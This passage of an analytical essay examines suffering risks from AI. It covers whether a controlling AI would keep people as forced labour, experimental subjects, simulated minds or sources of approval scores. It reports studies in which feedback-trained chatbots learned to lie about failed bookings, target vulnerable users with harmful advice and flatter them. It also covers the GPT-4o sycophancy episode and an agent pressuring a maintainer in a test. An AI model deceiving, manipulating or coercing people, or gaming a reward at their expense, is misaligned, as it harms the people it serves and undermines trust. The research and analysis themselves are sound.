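Upkeep covers food, housing and medical care. If the worker is free to leave, it becomes a wage high enough to persuade them to stay. Supervision covers giving instructions, checking the work, and guarding anyone who is not free to leave. The last term is the profit the AI gives up by spending its resources on this worker instead of something else.

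Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 units a year and costs an AI 30 in upkeep and 10 in supervision. Before capable robots exist, the AI's best alternative is to spend those 40 units on solar panels that return 50, so it gains 50 a year by keeping the worker. Then a robot becomes available that also costs 40 a year, including energy, repairs and a share of its purchase price, but produces goods worth 150. The AI now loses 50 a year by keeping the worker instead of using the robot.

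| Situation | Worker's output | Upkeep and supervision | Surplus from best other use | AI's gain from keeping the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capable robots | 100 | 40 | 10 | +50 |
| Capable robots exist, but factories cannot make any more of them this year | 100 | 40 | 10 | +50 |
| Robots are freely available | 100 | 40 | 110 | −50 |
| Robots are so common that the worker's goods lose 70% of their value | 30 | 40 | 0 or more | −10 or worse |

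The worker in the third row is as productive as before and still produces two and a half times what they cost. They lose their place because a robot produces more from the same 40 units. The worker in the fourth row no longer covers their own costs, so the AI would stop supporting them even if it had no better use for the resources. Something like this happened to British working horses. At some rate of pay they could all have stayed in work, but it would not have covered their feed, and their numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924.

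The replacement objection is weakest in the second row. If every robot factory is already running at full capacity, getting rid of a worker frees some food and a bed, which the AI can't turn into another robot. People also already exist, so an AI would not have to build them. Their small injuries heal on their own, and the world's tools and staircases fit them. People could therefore stay useful for some time after a better machine had been invented, until factories had produced enough of those machines.

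### Comparative advantage

Some people think trade would protect human workers even in the third row. They appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, explains the law with hot dogs before arguing that it offers people very little protection. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.)

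In his example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

Freedonia is faster at making both, but its lead is bigger in buns. It could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain from trading at any rate between those two numbers. At two buns per hot dog, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania works 45 instead of 50.

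If we put an AI in Freedonia's place and people in Sylvania's, the law seems to imply that the AI will always have a reason to buy something from people. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but replies that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, when workers have to eat. Under the law, Sylvanians get more than they would without trade, but not necessarily enough to live on. A person who needs ten buns a day and can get at most six by trading will starve despite gaining from trade.

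The law of comparative advantage also doesn't imply that trade is the stronger party's best option. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but if it could save three by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European colonisation of the Americas, where the labour of the inhabitants was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the inhabitants' land. He applies the same reasoning to sunlight. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but to buy even that much from a superintelligence, people would have to put the light to a use that the superintelligence valued more than its own best use, which would be surprising.

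Another difference is that Freedonia trades because its people have only so many hours, and any hour they spend making hot dogs can't go to making buns. But an AI with more chips and electricity can run more copies of itself. It lacks land, power and machines, which people would be using up.

The best counter-reply is that, even if all this is true, seizing things has drawbacks too. Sylvanians can fight back, and a war might destroy the very fields that Freedonia wanted. People, unlike horses, can strike, sabotage machines and form alliances. They also own land and factories, so they could live on rent even if their labour were worth nothing. Better technology could make dealing with people easier as well as conquering them, so a growing gap in power does not show which the AI would prefer. Leaving people alone might also take few resources. Yudkowsky himself calculates that all human bodies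 together run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly four millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing the food would take much more.

This argument is good when applied to an AI that people can still hurt, but much weaker when applied to a superintelligence with its own robots. Landlords can rely on rent only while somebody can make the tenant pay, and an AI would have to conquer the land only once to keep it for good. The period in which people could bargain with an AI is therefore likely to overlap with the period in which it needed their work. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that people would tend to lose their bargaining power and their usefulness together.

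### Trade, wages and force

Trade, wage work and forced labour differ in what happens to a person who refuses. A trader who declines an offer keeps their goods and carries on as before. A wage worker sells their time and follows instructions, but can quit if they are willing to lose the income. In forced labour, whoever is in charge punishes people for refusing or stops them from leaving. Under Ricardo's law, people gain from trade compared with not trading at all. That gain is not assured for captives, because they are beaten if they don't work.

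Luna's employees and the people on RentAHuman are doing wage work. Carson stays in a job he dislikes because he needs the money, as many people did long before AI. But wage work could become hard to distinguish from forced work even if no one makes a threat. If AI systems came to own most farmland and businesses, a worker could be legally free to quit but have nowhere else to go. Some agents have also tried to pressure people, including one that targeted a real software maintainer, someone who looks after a program that other people use, in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

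Large-scale forced labour would require an AI that could stop people from refusing to work and still needed their labour. It would have no reason to enslave anyone if good robots were already available. The danger would come in the years between the AI gaining control and robots becoming plentiful. Whether it used force then would depend on whether the savings on wages outweighed the cost of guards, sabotage and careless work.

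An AI without robots would also need people as guards. It might pay them, or control something everyone needed, such as food or electricity. It might also work through a government. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A regime that already forced people to work would need an AI only to direct them, and the resulting camps could exist even if the AI were not misaligned.

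### How long would an AI need workers?

The answer depends mostly on how fast robots could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it, the number of robots might double in about a year, though at one point they say a few years. Besides the calculation from wages, they use figures for American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. That implies a doubling time of about two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also uses data on American industry and arrives at roughly a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder as one of the people who suggested the method to them.

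These doubling times give a rough forecast. Suppose an AI starts with 100,000 robots, each of which does the work of six people. To replace three billion workers, it needs 500 million robots, which is 5,000 times as many, or a little over 12 doublings. At a steady rate of one doubling a year, that takes about 12 years. But robots should become cheaper as factories make more of them. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as cost trends in the wider economy suggest, the AI needs less than six years. If each doubling always takes two years, it needs about 25.

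All three figures could be too long, because car factories could switch to making robots and ordinary industrial robots could do some of the work, or too short, because they count only from when AI can control a robot's body as well as people control their own. Still, even the longest is very short by the standards of an s-risk. Three billion people working in misery for 25 years would be among the worst events in history, but it would total 75 billion years of human life, or only about nine years for each person alive today.

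Breeding more workers would not help the AI much. A human takes well over a decade to become a useful labourer, and in that time a robot population that doubled every year would have grown more than a thousandfold. Emulated workers would be far quicker to copy, but they would compete with other software rather than with robots.

Human labour could be needed for longer if something delayed the spread of robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of machine or factory could slow the whole process if it stayed expensive. They doubt that raw materials would run short, because past economies have found substitutes or mined more efficiently. A war that wrecked chip plants and robot factories but left most people alive could set the process back by decades. A law that banned autonomous factories while allowing AI managers could do the same, if the AI could not evade it. Such a law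 would keep people employed, but like any safeguard that makes humans indispensable, it would also give a more powerful AI a reason to hold on to them by force.

An AI might also keep some people as insurance in case its robots failed. It would need only a few, and would have reason to keep them healthy enough to work. Another AI might never replace its workers, because its goal referred to human work itself. For instance, if its developers had trained it to increase the number of people with jobs, even a cheap robot could not replace a person.

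Finally, the workers that replace people might be able to suffer. Davidson and Hadshar point to the human body as proof that something like a humanoid robot can be made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. To estimate how fast self-replicating machines could multiply, they look at animals with brains, such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. If the cheapest worker an AI could design were a living creature, bred to follow instructions and able to feel pain, suffering might continue after human labour ended.

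## People as sources of data

An AI that wanted people only for data might finish with them even sooner than one that wanted them for work, because data can be reused. A worker has to lay each cable separately, but a recording of one person laying cable could train a million robots and would still be useful after that person had died. The AI would need people for longer if it had questions that existing records could not answer, because it would then have to put people, or simulations of people, into new situations and see what they did.

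### What an AI might want to know

Human movement is probably the least worrying kind of data for an AI to collect. It could learn how people move by watching them do ordinary jobs, and an exhausted or injured worker would be a poor model for a robot.

An AI might also want to predict what people will do. It could use that knowledge to win an argument, hire reliable staff, or guess how a government would react on discovering its plans. It might want to know how people respond to pressure, such as which threats they give in to and how badly they can be treated before they revolt. Answering these questions is more dangerous because it could involve frightening or hurting people.

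But much of this knowledge would lose its value once the AI was firmly in control, just as a general has little reason to keep studying an enemy's army after it has been disarmed. If people could no longer threaten the AI, trade with it or work for it, how they react to threats would not affect its plans. The AI would then have no reason to keep people alive just to learn about them, unless the knowledge helped with something else.

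*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) suggests that a superintelligence might want to know how common aliens are and what they are likely to value. Humans would be the only technological species it had encountered, so they would be its best evidence about others. It could therefore have a reason to study people even after it had no other use for them.

### Observation, experiment and simulation

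Observation means recording what people do anyway. It does not require anyone to suffer, although an observer who wants to know how people behave in a famine has a reason not to prevent one. But observation often leaves the cause unclear. If workers under strict managers produce less, strictness may reduce output, or the company may send its strictest managers to sites that were already failing.

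An experiment can settle what effect managers have by assigning them at random. Most experiments on people need no suffering, but some do. To find out how terrified people behave, an experimenter may have to terrify them, because people who know the danger is fake may act differently. The suffering is then functional, since a painless version would not produce the same data. Other suffering in experiments is a by-product, like the boredom of a caged animal in a study of its diet.

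A simulation replaces people with a model. A traffic model that represents drivers as moving dots cannot hurt anyone. Brain emulations are at the other extreme, and would make extraordinarily good experimental subjects if they behaved like the originals. The writer Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, imagines digital people copying themselves to explore how different choices and surroundings would affect them. Two copies start out identical, so if they live in different surroundings and only one becomes depressed, the surroundings are a much better explanation than they would be for two different people. Karnofsky has in mind people who experiment on themselves, but an AI could run the same comparison on copies that had never agreed to it, then reset them and start again.

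Replacing laboratory animals with software copies could reduce suffering or increase it. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, describes a perfect software copy of an animal as the ideal laboratory animal and the logical endpoint of replacing animal experiments with computer models. If the copy feels nothing, every experiment moved into software spares a real mouse. If it feels what the mouse would have felt, laboratories could repeat a painful experiment thousands of times at almost no cost. Sandberg thinks we cannot know which is true and should err on the side of caution.

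This uncertainty affects how far Baumann's comparison between an AI's research and animal experiments holds. The comparison works well for motive, because most scientists who hurt animals want only the results. It works less well for scale, because laboratories have to buy, house and feed every animal. An AI experimenting on living people would have the same problem, so experiments on an astronomical scale would almost certainly need simulated subjects.

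### People who already supply data

Companies already pay people for data. Some workers label images or rate chatbots' answers, some check social media posts for violence and abuse, and some record themselves doing chores so that robots can learn the movements. Raters also serve a separate purpose, because an AI can learn to raise the scores they give. Moderation is probably the most distressing of these jobs, since it can mean watching footage of real killings, and some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress.

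Moderators' distress is a by-product, since the company needs only a correct decision about each post. But the company may still not pay to protect them. Suppose counselling for a hundred moderators costs $200,000 a year and prevents ten resignations, each of which would have cost the company $5,000 in recruitment and training. The counselling saves only $50,000, so a company that cared only about profit would not provide it, however much misery it prevented. It would provide counselling if a court ordered it to, or if moderators refused to work without it and were hard to replace.

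These jobs are therefore good evidence that organisations can cause suffering to get data without wanting anyone to suffer, but poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Companies employ moderators because software still makes mistakes that people can catch. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than the moderators, so it would be less likely to need them. It might also have no reason to fear courts, newspapers or resignations, which suggests that it would treat such workers worse if it did need them.

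### Mind crime

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses mind crime, whose victims exist only inside an AI's own computations. The version that involves simulated humans happens in five steps.

1. The AI needs to predict how people will behave.
2. It builds models of them and makes the models more detailed to improve the predictions.
3. Some of the models become detailed enough to be conscious.
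4. The AI runs them through many different situations, including unpleasant ones, to see how they respond.
5. It deletes them when they have nothing more to teach it.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, explains why the third step might happen by accident. An AI could create a person without intending to, because the best predictor of a person it can find may itself be a person. A companion article compares this with modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer needs to know how air flows over the wings and what forces act on the fan blades. As the predictions get finer, the calculation looks more and more like a detailed simulation of a plane in flight.

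A sceptic can also use the analogy to object that a simulated mind might never feel anything, just as a simulated plane never leaves the ground, however detailed it is. But a simulated calculator really does add numbers, so the third step depends on whether consciousness is more like flying or adding.

Arbital points out that a model could differ from its subject in many ways and still be a person. An AI also has no reason to stop at one model for each living human, since it might consider many possible versions of the same person. It might do so for purposes as ordinary as understanding the instructions on a toaster oven, where it could model the writer's mind to work out what the writer meant.

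The fifth step, deleting the simulations, matters less for s-risks than the fourth, where the suffering occurs. Deleting a conscious simulation may be a killing, but a painless deletion adds no suffering and ends any already under way. An AI studying how people respond to threats would have to threaten its models, and if fear was part of what it was trying to predict, it would learn little from models it had made unable to feel fear.

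Arbital says that the result could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedy to date but would not be an "astronomical disaster", because it would leave humanity's future intact. It could still be an s-risk if the suffering also vastly exceeded that of all the animals that have lived, because s-risks are defined only by the amount of suffering.

An AI could commit mind crime without being hostile. Sotala and Gloor list indifference to suffering as one cause, but they also describe an AI whose developers taught it to care only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently like theirs. It might look after every living person while mistreating the minds in its simulations, and people outside the computer might not notice. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that an AI might treat simulated people badly to work out how to treat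 real people well.

Some writers now use "mind crime" more broadly than Bostrom, who uses it for what happens inside an AI's own thinking. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports that a book by Rourke applies the term to any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, which would include overworking them.

### Simulating evolution

An AI interested in aliens could not learn much about them by modelling only modern humans. Earth is a single example, and any species able to ask how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did. The AI would want more examples to find out whether such planets are common.

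An advanced AI could create people by simulating the history of life. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might do so to locate the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads through space. If an AI simulated a thousand young planets, and life appeared on 900 of them but toolmaking on only three, it would conclude that the difficult step came after life began, and that it should expect to find microbes on many planets but meet few rival civilisations. Gloor imagines many such simulations of evolution running on planet-sized computers.

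If these simulations were detailed enough to contain sentient creatures, they could repeat the suffering of Earth's past. Most of the victims would be wild animals, and human-like beings would appear only near the end of a few runs. Research might therefore cause an s-risk this way, but only a small part of it would involve using people.

The AI would also have good reasons to leave things out. *Our Reality*, a speculative forum post, proposes that our universe is a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser to learn what kinds of rival superintelligence evolved life tends to create. According to the post, the maximiser would probably omit most of the detail of the cosmos and human history to save resources for its main goal. It might skip hundreds of millions of years of animal life and begin with the first toolmakers. But it would lose information by doing so, since what the toolmakers were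 like might depend on the animals before them.

An AI that gave suffering even a little weight could cause less of it. Gloor considers an AI that aims to create as much simulated happiness as possible but is willing to cooperate with people who want to reduce suffering. It could run fewer or coarser simulations of evolution and design its other software to be less likely to suffer. He thinks this might prevent most of the suffering the AI would otherwise cause, while perhaps giving up no more than 15% of the happiness it could have created. He offers the 15% figure as an illustration and does not derive it.

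### When the next experiment stops being worth it

Information differs from paperclips in that an AI gains less and less from collecting more of it about the same thing. Suppose an AI wants to know what proportion of people would give in to a certain threat, so it threatens some people and counts how many do. The typical error of its estimate halves each time it quadruples the number of people tested, which means that the squared error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number tested. If the AI's expected loss from a wrong estimate is proportional to the squared error, we can write that loss as V/n, where V is the loss it would expect after testing only one person. Testing one more person then saves it

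V/n − V/(n + 1) = V/(n(n + 1)).

The AI should stop testing when this saving falls below c, the cost of one more test, which happens when n is about √(V/c). If V is 1,000,000 units and c is 1 unit, n is about 1,000.

| People tested so far | Expected loss from error | Saving from testing one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,091 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Just under 1 |
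| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The AI tests 1,000 people and stops, because the next test would use slightly more resources than it saved. The number of tests grows with the square root of the question's importance, so if the question were a hundred times as important, the AI would test only ten times as many people. This is good news, since even enormous stakes would justify only a moderate number of tests on any one question.

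Simulation weakens this reassurance because it reduces c. If testing a simulated person took a trillionth of the resources needed to test a living one, the AI would run a billion tests per question instead of 1,000. If each lasted an hour, they would add up to about 114,000 years of experience. That is horrifying, but the AI would have to study more than 650,000 such questions to reach the 75 billion years of misery in the earlier example of three billion workers, which was too small to be an s-risk.

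The danger would come from having very many questions, or from simulations that lasted for lifetimes. An AI trying to predict how each person would respond in each possible situation would have far more questions than one trying to predict an average. Some answers would also go out of date as people and their circumstances changed. But an AI that controlled everyone's circumstances could prevent many of those changes, and would have fewer reasons to account for the rest.

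### Could an AI learn enough without hurting anyone?

The replacement objection applies to data as well as labour. A superintelligence could learn a great deal from a small amount of evidence, and it would already have many records of wars, prisons, famines and thousands of psychology experiments. If the AI in the example could learn as much from those records as from 1,000 tests, threatening even one more person would not be worthwhile to the AI.

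This is a strong argument against experiments on living people. It is weaker for unprecedented events, such as a population discovering that a machine has taken over its government, because even a very intelligent AI cannot extract an answer from records that do not contain it. Drawing conclusions from very little evidence may also take a lot of computation. An AI might avoid observing people by imagining them in great detail, which is how mind crime begins. Its ability to learn from little evidence would then protect living people at the risk of harming simulated ones.

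The other half of the objection is that useful simulations need not be conscious. Today's simulations of people are crude, but they can already produce recognisable social behaviour. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Joon Sung Park of the company Simile describes a simulated town, Smallville, whose software characters spread invitations to a party at a café. Some forgot to go, and one asked his crush to come with him. The simulation produced this behaviour without simulating a brain. This doesn't show that such characters could predict how real people would behave in a crisis, but a superintelligence could presumably build much better models without copying every neuron.

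Arbital accepts that an efficient model might calculate the probabilities of many possible reactions at once, without ever representing one specific human in full. But the article argues that a model can leave out a lot of a mind and still contain enough to be conscious. It adds that an AI with unlimited computing power would almost certainly make its best predictions of humans by simulating many possible versions of them, and that nobody knows how close a superintelligence would come to that limit.

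I expect an efficient AI to leave out much of the detail, since it has no reason to calculate anything that does not improve its predictions.

 Whether it also removed the suffering would depend on whether fear and pain were part of what made the predictions accurate.

A test for consciousness would help an AI that aimed to avoid harm. An Arbital article calls one version a "nonperson predicate". It would sort programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", and the AI would run only the first kind. The test could reject some programs that weren't people, but it could never clear one that was, and it would have to clear some models good enough to be useful. The article warns that an AI searching for the most accurate permitted model would tend to find any conscious ones the test had missed.

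In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that this is so difficult. An AI could learn roughly what its developers would object to and ask them about borderline cases, without a complete theory of consciousness. Yudkowsky replies that the AI might have to simulate people to learn what they would object to. Christiano's answer seems better for obvious cases, since an AI could easily guess that people would not want it to simulate them in torment. But their disagreement concerns an AI that tries to avoid mind crime. An AI that doesn't try to would have no use for the test, except perhaps to save computing power.

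### An AI with resources to spare

Gloor argues that the amount of such research depends on what else an AI could do with its resources. Every simulation takes matter and energy that a paperclip maximiser could have used to make paperclips, so it may run relatively few. He contrasts this with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping a single paperclip safe. Once the paperclip is in a vault, the protector has almost no other use for a galaxy's resources. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal would be in a similar position. In the earlier example, c would be close to zero, and the AI could keep running simulations long after a maximiser would have stopped.

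Even an AI with such a modest goal would still have reason to do more, because it could never be completely certain that the paperclip was safe. *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's similar example of an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips. After making them, the AI would still gain more from checking that there were ten than from doing nothing. A protector might likewise simulate possible alien attackers forever, because each simulation would make the paperclip very slightly safer.

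The same guide also gives a reason for doubt, suggesting that when goals take few resources to achieve, long-term investments in infrastructure should be less valuable than working directly on the goal. A protector might build a good vault and never acquire a galaxy. Gloor, by contrast, thinks a far-sighted AI that cares only about its reward would still colonise other galaxies for protection, for research and to keep its options open.

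Even a protector that controlled a galaxy could use its resources for things other than simulating frightened people, such as thickening the vault, building more sensors or moving away from unstable stars. Each of these would become less useful as the AI did more of it, so the simulations might still get a share, but only if they gave the AI information it could not get from models that used fewer resources. Gloor also notes that protectors might be easier to compromise with, and might agree to help a maximiser in exchange for some benefit. Every simulation would then use resources that could have helped the maximiser, and so reduce what the protector received in return.

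## People as the source of a score

An AI can replace labourers with robots and experimental subjects with good models, because what it wants from them can also come from other sources. But an AI might want people to approve of what it does, and a machine's approval would not satisfy that goal. Similarly, a comedian who wants to make people laugh cannot replace the audience with recorded laughter.

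The producer uses an audience as a means to something else, whereas the comedian's goal includes the audience. Cheaper technology can remove the need for a means, but an AI whose goal included people's responses would still need people even with all the robots and computers it could use. The replacement objection is therefore weaker here than it was for labour or data.

This is still instrumental treatment, even though people now appear in what the AI pursues for its own sake. The AI pursues their approval, and they matter to it only because approval can't exist without someone to give it. A comedian who cared only about laughter would be willing to pump laughing gas into the theatre. The AI would likewise keep people because their activity served its goal, whatever that did to their welfare, which is what instrumental treatment means.

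The phrase "source of a score" fits people less well as the score gets closer to measuring their welfare. An AI that maximised how well people's lives went, in every respect that mattered to them, would also get its score from people, but we would say it cared about them. The worrying scores are those that usually rise with welfare but can rise without it, such as approval, time spent on an app, output per worker or reported relief.

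### From training signal to learned goal

An AI could acquire such a goal without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a common way to train a chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

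Developers can reward a model for something several steps removed from what they want. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the chatbots more, but it could not train them directly on usage figures, because no formula links a small change in the model to a change in how often people come back. Annotators therefore ranked responses by how engaging they were, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their preferences. The chatbot then learned to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

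The twelfth version of the chatbot scored better with the reward model without becoming more engaging. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred the new version's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually managed between 50% and 65%. But when Meta tested it on the public, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta has since treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

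A further gap can open between the reward and whatever the model ends up pursuing. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that earns many thumbs-ups might be trying to help people, to please them, to agree with them, or to raise the number of thumbs-ups on record. If all four earn roughly the same score during training, the score cannot determine which one the model learns. (Today's chatbots may have nothing as coherent as a goal, only habits that earned high scores.)

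A model can learn the wrong behavior even from a reward signal that is usually accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that if most of users' claims are true, rewarding agreement will usually be right, but the model may learn to agree in general, including when the user is wrong. Rewarding relief could cause a similar problem. An AI trained on people already in pain would learn that relieving them earns a reward, but would get no practice in leaving happy people alone.

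### Training a model to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down, then had it talk to more users and repeated the process. They used 128,000 opening prompts across four settings.

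- In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and drug abuse.
- In the booking setting, the tool for buying tickets returned an error that users could not see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
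- In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers also tried a version of the therapy setting in which only a few users did. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them to take drugs, while giving everyone else proper advice. An AI that pursued approval might therefore treat most people well simply because doing so earns their approval.

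The researchers tried to fix the problem by adding ordinary safety data to the training. Even when this made up three-quarters of the data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. In the booking setting, they had another model discard harmful conversations before training. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

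It is unclear what goal, if any, the chatbot had acquired. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That could be a sincere but warped concern for users, or a rationalisation that training had encouraged. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers programmed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so it can't show how common such users are among real people. It does show that a fairly simple training method can find them if they exist, and that ordinary tests might not reveal what the model has learned.

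### Approval from real people

In the best-known case involving real users, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, the model underlying ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

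OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it on the strength of their response. The episode shows that a company can release a worse model because people approve of it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

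Two newer studies suggest that people's approval is not the main source of flattery in language models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had picked the better response to a prompt. In one dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second dataset and 1.5 in the third. The gap also depended on who was judging and why. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to a public chatbot-ranking site favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

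Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears in training. They took three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training and gave every copy three sycophancy tests. Before the models were trained on preferences between responses, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. This preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues think most of the sycophancy comes from the text and example conversations used earlier in training.

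These findings make it less likely that ordinary preference training is already making models strongly disposed to seek approval. But neither study tested a model trained on repeated rounds of ratings from its own users, as the model in Williams's experiment was. A model trained on a fixed set of judgments can't learn which of its own tricks work on which people.

### Engagement and what it leaves out

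Meta's chatbots show that training for engagement can work on real people. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

Returning to an assistant or continuing to talk to it doesn't show that people are better off. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether users will return within six hours, and acknowledges that some may return because the assistant failed to help them. People may also keep talking for reasons that are bad for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long as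 after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to discuss romance. A system that learned to prolong conversations could exploit the pattern either way.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In simulated sales, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.

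Whether people approve also depends on when they are asked. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that affirming users tends to score well in short-term evaluations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes very rare cases from real conversations in which later feelings varied. Some people sent a partner or relative messages they had asked an AI to write and regretted it at once. One said "it wasn't me". A rating collected when the draft appeared would not have reflected this regret. Others came to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and most of them expressed no regret, so even a later rating would not have shown the problem.

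In all these examples, a company chose what to measure, and people could close the app. They show that a proxy can rise while welfare falls, but not that an AI would keep people in misery to raise it. That would depend on whether misery produced a higher score than contentment.

### Relief that requires distress

Reported relief is the clearest example of a score that misery could raise. Suppose that people honestly rate their distress from 0 to 10, and that an AI earns one point each time someone's distress falls by one but loses nothing when it rises. Anna stays at 1 all year, so the AI earns no points from her. Ben's distress climbs to 8 every morning and falls to 2 every evening, so the AI earns six points from him each day.

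| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Always 1 | Moves between 8 and 2 |
| Average distress | 1 | About 5 |
| Relief per day | 0 | 6 |
| Relief per year | 0 | 2,190 |

Anna has by far the better life but adds nothing to the AI's score. The AI would treat her the way it treats Ben if it could. Towell imagines a similar cycle, in which an AI tries to learn what people value from their choices. It notices that people in pain very strongly prefer relief, so it hurts people and then relieves their pain to satisfy that preference.

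Ben's suffering is functional. The guard who beats prisoners to make them dig could switch to a painless method, but the AI never could, because Ben's distress cannot fall from 8 to 2 unless it has first been at 8.

Subtracting every rise from the score would remove the reward for repeating the cycle. If d₀ is someone's distress at the start and dₙ is their distress after n measurements, the score becomes

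(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ.

Everything in between cancels out, so Ben now contributes 6 − 6 = 0 over a full day. But the AI would still gain more from someone who started at 8 and ended at 1 than from Anna, who started at 1. If it controlled when the measurements began, it could make people miserable beforehand. It could also create new people who were in distress from the start.

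Even with the original score, terrible suffering would not necessarily earn the most points. Suppose that going from 2 to 8 and back takes a day, but going from 1 to 3 and back takes only six hours. Four small cycles a day earn 8 points and one large cycle earns 6, so the AI would score higher by causing frequent mild discomfort. The large cycle would earn more if people were disproportionately grateful for large improvements. For example, if the score were the square of each fall, the large cycle would earn 36 points a day and the four small ones only 16.

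### Average scores and total scores

A single person in Ben's position is not an s-risk. Whether an AI has an incentive to create billions more people like him depends on whether it maximises an average score or a total.

If n people have an average score of A, adding someone with a score of s changes the average by (s − A)/(n + 1) and the total by s. For ten people who each score 6, the average changes by (s − 6)/11.

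| | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 6 | 60 |
| Add someone who scores 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Add someone who scores 2 | 5.6 | 62 |
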